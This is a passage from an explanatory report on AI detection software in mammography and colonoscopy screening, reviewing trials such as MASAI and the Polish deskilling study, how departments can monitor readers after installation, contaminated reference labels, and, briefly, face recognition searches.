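The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. Fenton's team calculated that the software led to about 157 recalls for each additional cancer found.

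The software was not assigned to facilities at random. Before adopting it, the seven facilities recalled fewer women than the other 36, which recalled 112 per 1,000, so drift towards the average could explain part of the increase. It can't easily explain why their rate rose past that average to 132 per 1,000. The results were similar when the researchers left out each facility's first three months with the software, so a brief adjustment period is an unlikely explanation.

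A follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found much less harm. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that installed the software, recalls rose from 84 to 89 per 1,000, and sensitivity did not measurably change. The first seven facilities may have been unusual, or radiologists may have become better at dismissing false marks.

In 2015, researchers from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium compared digital mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection software from 2003 to 2009, when clinics were still moving from film to digital images. The 271 radiologists in the study had read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's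 first year with the software did not change the result.

Most worryingly, the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways had a sensitivity of 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. The comparison used the same radiologists but different women, and radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult images. They had also read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the usual rate, about 225 of those would have come from women with cancer, so the gap of six percentage points amounts to about 14 cancers. The researchers advised caution about this result.

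### Why the older software failed

The simplest explanation for why the software didn't help is that the model was weak. In the study with 19 radiologists, the model marked the cancer in only about half of the women who had one and put marks on 82% of the healthy cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer. But a weak model alone doesn't explain why recalls rose in Fenton's study, since they would not have risen if radiologists had ignored the software.

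The number of false marks is a better explanation for the extra recalls. Fenton's team noted that such software placed up to four marks on an average screening examination, and that radiologists met nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one. A radiologist who accepts even a tiny share of the false marks will recall many more healthy women. One who learned to dismiss nearly all marks would recall no more women than before, but would also gain little from the true ones. This would fit the later results, in which recalls hardly changed.

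Radiologists did not dismiss every mark, however. In the 2015 study, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ with the software (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it). This early form of cancer has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. It often appears as specks of calcium, which the software was good at marking. Radiologists found slightly fewer invasive cancers with the software (2.9 per 1,000, compared with 3.0), but that difference could be due to chance. The marks may have drawn their attention to calcium specks and away from other signs of cancer.

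A change in how the 107 radiologists read images could also explain their lower sensitivity, because in laboratory tests of wrong prompts, people missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked. But neither American study recorded what the software marked on each image, or whether the radiologist searched the image before looking at the marks. Without those records, researchers can't tell whether a radiologist who missed a cancer stopped searching early or saw a correct mark and dismissed it.

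*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a British trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using the older software with two readers working without it. Both approaches found about the same number of cancers, but the single reader with the software recalled slightly more women. Software from the same generation could therefore still be useful when it replaced a second reader, at least among British readers, who are used to a service with fewer recalls.

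### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI is the largest completed randomised trial of a newer model in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to screening with the model or to standard double reading. A computer assigned the women after their mammograms, so neither they nor the staff taking the images knew the group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes what the radiologists did.

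In the group with the model, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which its makers had calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each level. The score determined the rest:

| Score | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score only |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks with a score for each marked region |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks with a score for each marked region |
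| Top 1% of scores | Two | The same, with a special flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

The software hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on at the end of each reading. The risk score was visible from the start, in the list of cases and next to the image. In the other group, two radiologists read each examination with no output from the model. In both groups, a reader could send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

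The trial's main purpose was to check that the new arrangement didn't lead to many more interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues reported these results in 2026:

| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
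| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found cancers at a 29% higher rate. The reduction in reading time would be smaller than 44% if each reading took longer with the model.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower under the new arrangement (a ratio of 0.88), as headlines reported, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

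Screening with the model found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may still help the women. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Reassuringly, the least aggressive grade of carcinoma in situ did not increase, but among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the next screening rounds would help show how many diagnoses were simply made earlier, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the group screened with the model.

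This also affects how to read the sensitivity figures, which are 338 of 420 cancers, compared with 262 of 355 in the double-read group. Since the women were assigned at random, both groups probably started with about the same number of cancers. The double-read total is smaller because it leaves out cancers that neither the radiologists nor the women themselves had noticed by the end of follow-up. If that group also had about 420 cancers, the two radiologists found only 62% of them.

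### Why MASAI tests the whole system

MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening service, including the model, its threshold, the order of work and the radiologists' habits. The comparison also included software failures. The software could not process 342 examinations, so two radiologists read them in the usual way, and the researchers kept these women in the group with the model.

Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. But they knew which group they were reading and may have tried harder with the new system. Working with the model could also have changed how they read without it, which would bias the comparison in a direction that is hard to predict.

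The radiologists may have become better at using the model during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the first 80,033 women, among whom radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the model and 5.1 without it. Subtracting those cancers from the final counts leaves about 7.2 per 1,000 with the model and 4.5 without it for the last quarter of the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the model and came to trust it, partly because they heard what happened to the women they recalled. The improvement could also be due to chance, and some of the wider gap comes from the fall in the detection rate without the model.

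### Why it can't show how often readers were misled

Nobody recorded what the radiologists in the group with the model would have decided without it, and the model never scored the other group's images. The trial therefore lacks the data to fill in the table of eight combinations from the lung pathology study.

Its designers hoped the score would create what they call a beneficial bias, making radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high scores. This is sensible if the score adds information, but the score comes from the same image the radiologist is reading, and Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists count such shared evidence twice. When the model gives a low score to a woman with cancer, the bias makes an omission error more likely, and no second radiologist looks at her images.

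The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scores were in the top group, although they had been told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. The other 400 or so received a normal result. Some of these dismissals spared healthy women unnecessary tests, and others may have been automation neglect.

The team can recover some of the missing information. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that they are now running the model on the images from the double-read group and reviewing missed cancers. They will then be able to compare how many of the low-scoring cancers radiologists found in each group. That would show whether detection was worse when radiologists saw the low score, but a difference would not be due to the score alone, because two radiologists read these images in the double-read group and only one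 did in the other.

A future trial could avoid the problem with two changes to its software. In the group with the model, the software could require each radiologist to save a decision before seeing any score or mark. In the other group, it could run the model and store the output without showing it. The first change would alter the system being tested, because radiologists would answer before seeing the model's output, unlike in MASAI.

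Two European programmes without random assignment report similar gains. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that among 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and recalls fell by about a fifth. Other changes over the same years may have contributed to the Danish figures.

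### Colonoscopy in Veterans Affairs hospitals

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Randomised trials found that the software raises this rate, but studies of ordinary practice mostly found no benefit.

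Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, tested it in the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the department installed the devices at 42 randomly selected facilities, while 97 others continued without them. The researchers compared more than 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after that date:

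| Adenoma detection rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with the software | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points, or about one more patient found to have an adenoma in every 20 examinations. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes this as a 22% higher likelihood, but 22% is the increase in the odds. With rates near 50%, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose by only about a tenth.

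Random selection matters here because hospitals that choose to buy new equipment may also be improving in other ways. Among doctors who started below the 40% benchmark, 55% reached it after their hospital got the software, but so did 20% of those at the control facilities. With only a before-and-after comparison, evaluators might have credited the software with all of the improvement.

Doctors improved by a similar amount whatever their starting level, including those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of examinations. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected weaker doctors to benefit more. Examinations did not take noticeably longer, and doctors did not remove more harmless tissue. Still, half of the 124 doctors surveyed felt that the software gave too many false alerts, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

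The study measured the effect of having the device in the room. Researchers had no record of whether the doctor switched it on in each examination, although about three-quarters of those surveyed said they used it for more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, the effect of having it available is more useful to know than the effect of using it, because the hospital's own doctors won't always use it either.

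The benefit to patients of finding the extra adenomas is less clear. The software did not significantly change how many cancers doctors found, or how often they detected sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. The researchers had no data on polyp size, so many of the additional polyps may have been small and unlikely to turn into cancer. They also could not tell whether doctors lose skill after using the software for a long time. The department has since decided to buy the devices for all of its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

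### General radiologists and a specialist safety net

About 70% of American women have their mammograms read by general radiologists, who interpret many kinds of images. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, summarises a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 that followed 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists as their clinics introduced a newer system. The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The specialists' rate with the system was about the same (4.76) and had not changed significantly. The general radiologists' recalls rose from 90.6 to 104 per 1,000, or about 11 more recalls for each additional cancer detected, compared with 157 in Fenton's calculation for the older software.

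Pesapane contrasted this study with the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment to argue that the human makes the difference. But the clinics changed the workflow as well as the display. McCabe, Louis and colleagues describe a two-stage system in *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*. The software first shows boxes and levels of suspicion while the general radiologist reads the images. If she doesn't recall a woman whose images the software rates as highly suspicious, a breast specialist reviews the case. Some of the additional cancers may therefore be ones that the general radiologist dismissed and the specialist caught. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to count the cancers in women whom the general radiologist recalled before any specialist review.

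The specialist review could also lead the first reader to recall more women, to avoid being corrected by the expert who checks her dismissals. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. An editorial published with the study raised concerns about the review's efficiency.

The evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial's in other ways too. The study compared results before and after the clinics introduced the system, so other changes over that time could have contributed to the difference. It had no data on interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers the new arrangement missed. The lead author works for DeepHealth, the company that makes the system.

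### The British trial of nearly 700,000 women

The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is meant to test several products in one national service. When the government announced the trial in February 2025, it planned to start that April and test five AI systems at 30 sites, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The first site, in Cambridge, began recruiting in November 2026. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women, while the organisers say nearly 700,000. Recruitment should take about three years.

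Two people currently read every mammogram in the British programme. Faisal (2026), in *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, writes that the model would act as the second reader for most images, and that women take part unless they opt out. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that at least one radiologist will still read every image during the trial. The health service will change its routine only if the new arrangement proves as safe and effective as the current one.

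The trial could be large enough to settle the question MASAI left open. If half of the 660,000 women were screened with the model and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, each group would have about 580 of them, compared with 82 and 93 in MASAI. Researchers could then measure a difference to within about 12% either way, rather than about 30%. The British programme also screens women less often, so there should be more interval cancers and a more precise estimate.

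Using five products could show whether the choice of model matters, but only if the trial separates the products' effects from differences between sites. If each site used just one product, a product might look better because it went to sites with better readers. The models may also be several years old by the time the trial's results appear. MASAI's results on interval cancers likewise appeared in 2026 but describe a version of the software from 2021. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

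### What separates the successes from the failure

The results from breast screening look like this side by side:

| | Cancers found per 1,000, without → with software | Recalls per 1,000, without → with software |
|---|---|---|
| Older software, seven American facilities, 1998–2002 | 4.15 → 4.20 | 101 → 132 |
| Older software, American clinics, 2003–2009 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 91 → 87 |
| MASAI, Sweden | 5.0 → 6.4 | 19 → 21 |
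| Newer system, American general radiologists | 3.76 → 4.99 | 91 → 104 |

The newer models are almost certainly better, and they mark fewer examinations. In MASAI, the software could show marks only on examinations scoring 8 or more, about three in ten by design, whereas the older software marked most healthy mammograms. Radiologists who see fewer false marks have more reason to take each mark seriously.

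But the newer systems also changed how doctors worked. In MASAI, the radiologists searched before seeing any marks, and a second radiologist read the images with the highest scores. In the American study, a specialist checked suspicious cases that the first reader had dismissed. Both arrangements allow a second reader to accept a correct mark that the first rejected, which the older software usually did not. In colonoscopy, the doctor can move the camera for a closer look, and a laboratory soon reports whether the tissue she removed was an adenoma. False marks therefore take her little effort to check, and she quickly learns which marks to trust.

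The radiologists also differed in how much they read. Eleven of MASAI's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. After the seven facilities in Fenton's study installed the software, radiologists who had read more than 2,000 mammograms in the previous year interpreted only about half of the facilities' mammograms. But high volume can't be essential if general radiologists in the United States gained more than specialists.

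Because the model, the arrangement and the readers all changed together, these studies can't show how much each contributed. A better model might have succeeded even with the old arrangement, and the old software might have done less harm if a second person had reviewed its marks, as the British result from 2008 hints. Researchers could isolate the arrangement's effect by giving every group the same model and randomising only how they use it. For example, one group of radiologists might see the marks from the start and another only after searching the image. Such a trial would need to be large, since Fenton's team estimated that measuring an effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

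### What a single clinic can learn from its own trial

A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year could assign half of them to the new system at random. If the benefit were as large as in MASAI, the clinic would expect to find about 64 cancers with the model and 50 without it. A gap that wide would arise about one time in five even if the model made no difference. Interval cancers would be rarer still, with perhaps 16 in one group and 18 in the other. One clinic therefore can't confirm within a year that the model prevents missed cancers, and has to rely on large trials for that.

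A clinic trial can detect a rise in false alarms much sooner. If recalls rose as they did at Fenton's seven facilities, a clinic with 2,000 women in each group would expect 264 recalls with the software and 202 without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year could enroll both groups in about ten weeks. It could then change the threshold or the arrangement before the software became routine.

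## Checking skills and errors after installation

A system that did well in its trial can get better or worse over the following years even if the model doesn't change. Radiologists may learn which marks to trust, but they may also relax, read faster or lose practice at searching images alone. In the earlier break-even example, the radiologist and the model together find 84.9% of cancers. If she learns to recall 96% of marked cancers instead of 93%, this rises to about 87.5%. If her detection of unmarked cancers slips from 39% to 25%, it falls to 82.8%. The model's own sensitivity is 85% in both cases, so testing the software alone would not reveal either change.

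Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after regularly working with automated help. It matters most when the model misses something or stops working, for example after a cyber-attack. But practising one part of a job less is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study described below, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a doctor who leaves some polyp detection to software may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

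### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres installed polyp-detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The date determined whether the software switched on automatically, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

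The researchers compared 1,443 unaided examinations from about three months before and three months after installation. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived. They also reported the aided examinations from the later period:

| | Unaided, before installation | Unaided, after installation | Aided, after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
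| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The data are compatible with a fall in unaided detection of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six), so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones, but the study included too few advanced growths to be sure.

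The detection rate fell more among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%). If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the women. The women made up a quarter of the doctors but accounted for about two-thirds of the decline, and they had started with unusually high rates. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean.

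### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. Over the same period, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload left doctors more tired or with less time. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

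The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether all of the later patients were assigned to unaided examinations at random.

Detection was also lower than expected in the examinations done with the software. A trial of the same product had found a relative increase in detection of about 20%, which would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the doctors reached only 25.3% with the software on. Detection would fall both with and without the software if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. A general loss of attention would have the same effect, so the result doesn't rule out harm from the software. But a loss of unaided skill alone doesn't easily explain the low detection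 rate with the software on.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the picture while polyp software was running, and another in which people detected fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected computer support. If doctors have only become used to waiting for the software to draw a box, they might recover quickly once reminded to search, but a lost skill would require training.

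*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the study by Budzyń and his co-authors, and treats that evidence as an early signal. In their reply to letters about the study, they also call it hypothesis-generating.

If the decline is real, Budzyń and colleagues point out, earlier trials comparing aided with unaided examinations would overstate the software's benefit, because doctors who regularly use it would do worse than usual in the unaided group. In the Polish data, the aided rate after installation was 2.9 percentage points above the unaided rate in the same period, but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before installation. Zhou replies that the argument applies only to trials whose unaided examinations came from doctors already exposed to the software. The Veterans Affairs study avoids this problem because its control hospitals did not have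 the devices. The problem could affect MASAI, where the same radiologists read for both groups. Detection without the model fell late in that trial, although chance could easily explain the fall.

### No loss in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of skill over three years at one Japanese centre. The centre installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to as many similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results fall above or below an expected rate, which makes a lasting change easier to see. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before installation improved even in unaided examinations, and the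 other doctors' unaided results did not change significantly.

In February 2026 the journal published an exchange of letters about these results. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that doctors had found more of the most dangerous growths without the software, and suggested that it distracts doctors with trivial polyps. Okumura's team reported in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without it and 72 with it.

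The groups were the same size, so the difference in high-grade adenomas is well within chance. The percentages in the reply, 4.6% and 3.0%, make it look much larger. But 79 is 3.4% of 2,356 patients, which matches neither figure, so the percentages are probably shares of all the growths that doctors found. If doctors found more small polyps with the software, the same number of dangerous growths would make up a smaller share.

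The difference in cancers is harder to attribute to chance. Okumura's team replies that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so the software would have made little difference to finding them. They add that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. This defence weakens their main conclusion, because if sicker patients were examined without the software, unaided detection could have held steady while the doctors' skill declined. Doctors may also improve naturally over three years, and the study had no group who worked without the software throughout.

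A Norwegian trial took the software away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
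| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after removal differed significantly from those before. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results provide little evidence about lasting effects.

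Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may lose the habit of waiting for the box after they stop using the software.

Trainees might even benefit from using the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with it did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

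Longer use may do more harm than these studies could detect. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study based on staff accounts of AI in radiotherapy planning, also reports a loss of skill in manual planning and quality checking.

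### A trial that could decide the question

To settle the question, researchers would need to randomise doctors or whole centres, rather than only patients, to work with or without the software. Every doctor would do some unaided examinations on randomly chosen days before installation, during use and after removal. Comparison with the doctors who never had the software would show how much of any change came from workload, season or ordinary learning. Results after removal would show whether doctors recover any lost skill. The researchers would also need to record inspection times and how they randomly assigned patients to days.

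Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the software. But a doctor who loses skill while using the software may carry that loss into a later period without it. Researchers could avoid this by installing the software at different centres in random order, with long gaps between installations, and comparing centres that have it with those still waiting.

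To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group. For a fall half as large, it would need about 3,400. Both numbers are minimums, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

### What a department can monitor

A single department can still notice some changes if it collects several months of unaided results before installation as a baseline. After installation, it should log the model's version, threshold and output for every image, along with the reader's decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* has an appendix on the effects of software and scanner updates. The log should include the dates of these updates too, because without them the department could mistake a change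 in the images for a change in its readers.

The simplest way to use the log is to count disagreements between reader and model. If readers suddenly dismiss more marks, the model may be producing more false ones, perhaps because of a new scanner. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* quotes a speaker's estimate that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports. In a department with 20,000 examinations a year, that could mean 1,000 to 2,000 cases, so a reviewer may have to check a random sample. Counting disagreements can't reveal a tumour that both the reader and the model missed.

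The department should also track how often readers overrule the model and who was right. Radiologists rejected the lung-clot model's findings less often after the first year, which could mean that they had learned to judge its findings or that they had become less critical. Suppose a model marks 100 scans each year, 20 of them wrongly. In the first year, readers dismiss 30 marks, 15 of them false, and so accept five false marks. In the second year, they dismiss only 15 marks. If they have learned to judge the marks, 14 of those 15 might be false. If they have become less critical, only seven or eight might be false, and they will accept 12 or 13 false marks.

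Further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but nobody biopsies a mark that the reader dismisses, so the dismissal looks correct unless a cancer appears later. Early figures therefore make readers who dismiss many marks look more accurate than they are. To reduce this bias, another radiologist can review a random sample of dismissed marks, mixed with other images, without seeing the earlier decisions.

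Reading time can show that readers are speeding up, especially on images without marks, where they have to search unaided. The department should look at those images separately, because the overall average could stay the same if readers spent longer on marked images and less time on the rest. But faster readers may just be more efficient, and software that sorts cases can change the mix each reader sees and therefore their reading time. The time between timestamps can also include phone calls and other interruptions. In colonoscopy, removing a polyp takes time, so a doctor who finds more polyps may appear slower.

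The department can measure detection directly by inserting old mammograms with known cancers into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did in their study of rare cancers. It can choose cancers that the current version of the model leaves unmarked. Adding fifty such cases a year to 20,000 examinations would raise the share of cancers only from 0.6% to about 0.85%, so the work would still resemble screening. Someone has to intercept the reports on these test cases before they reach a patient. The results can mislead if readers recognise the old images, or if the chosen cancers are easier or harder than those the model usually misses. The department should also add healthy test cases to measure specificity.

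Finally, the department can schedule sessions in which readers work without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend these as practice, along with separate audits of performance with and without AI. The department should choose the days at random rather than rely on quiet days or days when the software breaks down, which may differ from the rest. Readers will know the software is off and may try harder than usual, which would hide a decline in their skills. Patients whose images are read in these sessions also lose any benefit of the software. In mammography, readers can instead save their own answer before seeing the model's output. But they may search less carefully when they expect help, so this measures something slightly different from performance without the software.

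Nobody knows yet whether unaided sessions preserve skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### How long a department would have to wait

Suppose a department screens 20,000 women a year and, as in the earlier example, its model leaves 18 of 120 cancers unmarked. Readers would find about 13 of these at a detection rate of 71% and about seven at 39%. If the true rate were still 71%, readers would find seven or fewer by chance only about once in 200 years, so the department would have good reason to investigate a count that low.

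Smaller changes are much harder to see. At a detection rate of 61%, readers would find about 11 of the 18. But even at 71%, they would find 11 or fewer in about one year in four. The table shows how much data a department would need for an 80% chance of detecting a change between two periods of equal length, using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance:

| Change in detection of unmarked cancers | Unmarked cancers needed in each period | Time per period for one department | Similar departments needed if each period lasts one year |
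|---|---|---|---|
| 71% to 39% | 34 | 2 years | 2 |
| 71% to 51% | 90 | 5 years | 5 |
| 71% to 61% | 350 | 19 years | 20 |

The actual wait would be longer, because the department learns about many missed cancers only when they cause symptoms or appear at the next screening. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees only four or five cancers that the model leaves unmarked. That is too few to measure how well she detects them, so test cases are the only practical way to check.

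Departments can gather evidence faster by pooling data. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that lets radiology facilities compare their results with those of others using the same or similar products. It collects the model's results, information from radiologists' reports, and details of the patients and examinations. But a report written after the radiologist saw the model's output doesn't show what she would have decided alone, so departments would also need to save radiologists' unaided answers.

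A pooled average can also hide opposite changes. If detection rose by ten points in half the departments and fell by ten in the rest, the average would stay the same. Departments should therefore pool their data to detect a general trend but still check each site for large changes.

### When the model helps write the answer key

All of these checks depend on a reference standard. If radiologists wrote a department's reports with the model's help, using those reports as the standard means scoring the model against answers it influenced. A department may be tempted to use them because they are available immediately.

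In the department with 120 cancers, suppose readers find 95 of the 102 that the model marks and seven of the 18 that it doesn't. Their reports contain 102 cancers, 95 of which the model marked, so its sensitivity appears to be 93% when it is actually 85%. If readers become less careful and find only four of the unmarked cancers, the reports contain 99 cancers and the model's apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, even though the model hasn't changed. In both cases the readers appear to find every cancer, because the ones they missed are not in the reports.

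The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues had a related problem, although its model had only learned from the public collection's labels and had not helped to create them. When answers were scored by those labels, seeing the model's output turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 125. Of that gain, 90 came from the 23 images that the panel found uncertain. When answers on the 27 clear images were scored by the panel's grades, seeing the output corrected 61 wrong answers and made 40 right answers wrong.

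The labels also changed which students seemed to be better readers. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the collection's labels, but more accurate, though not significantly, when scored against the panel's grades. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from this, but a department that ranks its radiologists against doubtful labels could send the wrong people for retraining.

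To avoid contaminated labels, the department can use diagnoses from biopsies and cancer registries, and follow up women whom both the reader and the model considered healthy. For conditions without a definitive test, it can ask several specialists to read a random sample independently, without seeing the model's output or the original report, and let them mark cases as uncertain. The sample has to include cases on which the reader and the model agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

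The department should also record whether each labeller had seen the model's output. If a vendor later trains a new version on the department's reports, tumours that the old model and its readers both missed will enter the training data as healthy tissue. The new model may learn to leave similar tumours unmarked, and a test against similar reports would count this as correct.

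## Applying the same tests to face matching and visual inspection

A breast clinic eventually learns from biopsies and cancer registries which of its decisions were wrong, but a border officer who lets an impostor through, or a detective who picks the wrong face from a list, may never find out. Many border officers and detectives also have little training in comparing faces, so results from radiologists may not apply to them.

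### One photo against another, or against millions

Face recognition software converts each photo into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. In a one-to-one comparison, for example at a passport gate, it compares the traveller with the passport photo and reports a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photo, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera, with every photo in a database. The user gets a ranked list of the most similar faces and has to decide whether any is the right person. A search set to return the top eight candidates will return eight faces even if the right person isn't in the database.

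The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. If it is one in a million, an impostor at a passport gate has almost no chance of passing. But a police search of ten million photos compares the face with every photo, so it produces about ten false matches. To get a false match in only one search in 1,000, the police would need a threshold with a false match rate of one in ten billion.

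The strangers at the top of the list are the closest lookalikes among ten million people. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) note in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that algorithms are more likely to confuse people of the same gender, age and race. So the user can't rely on the obvious differences that would rule out most strangers.

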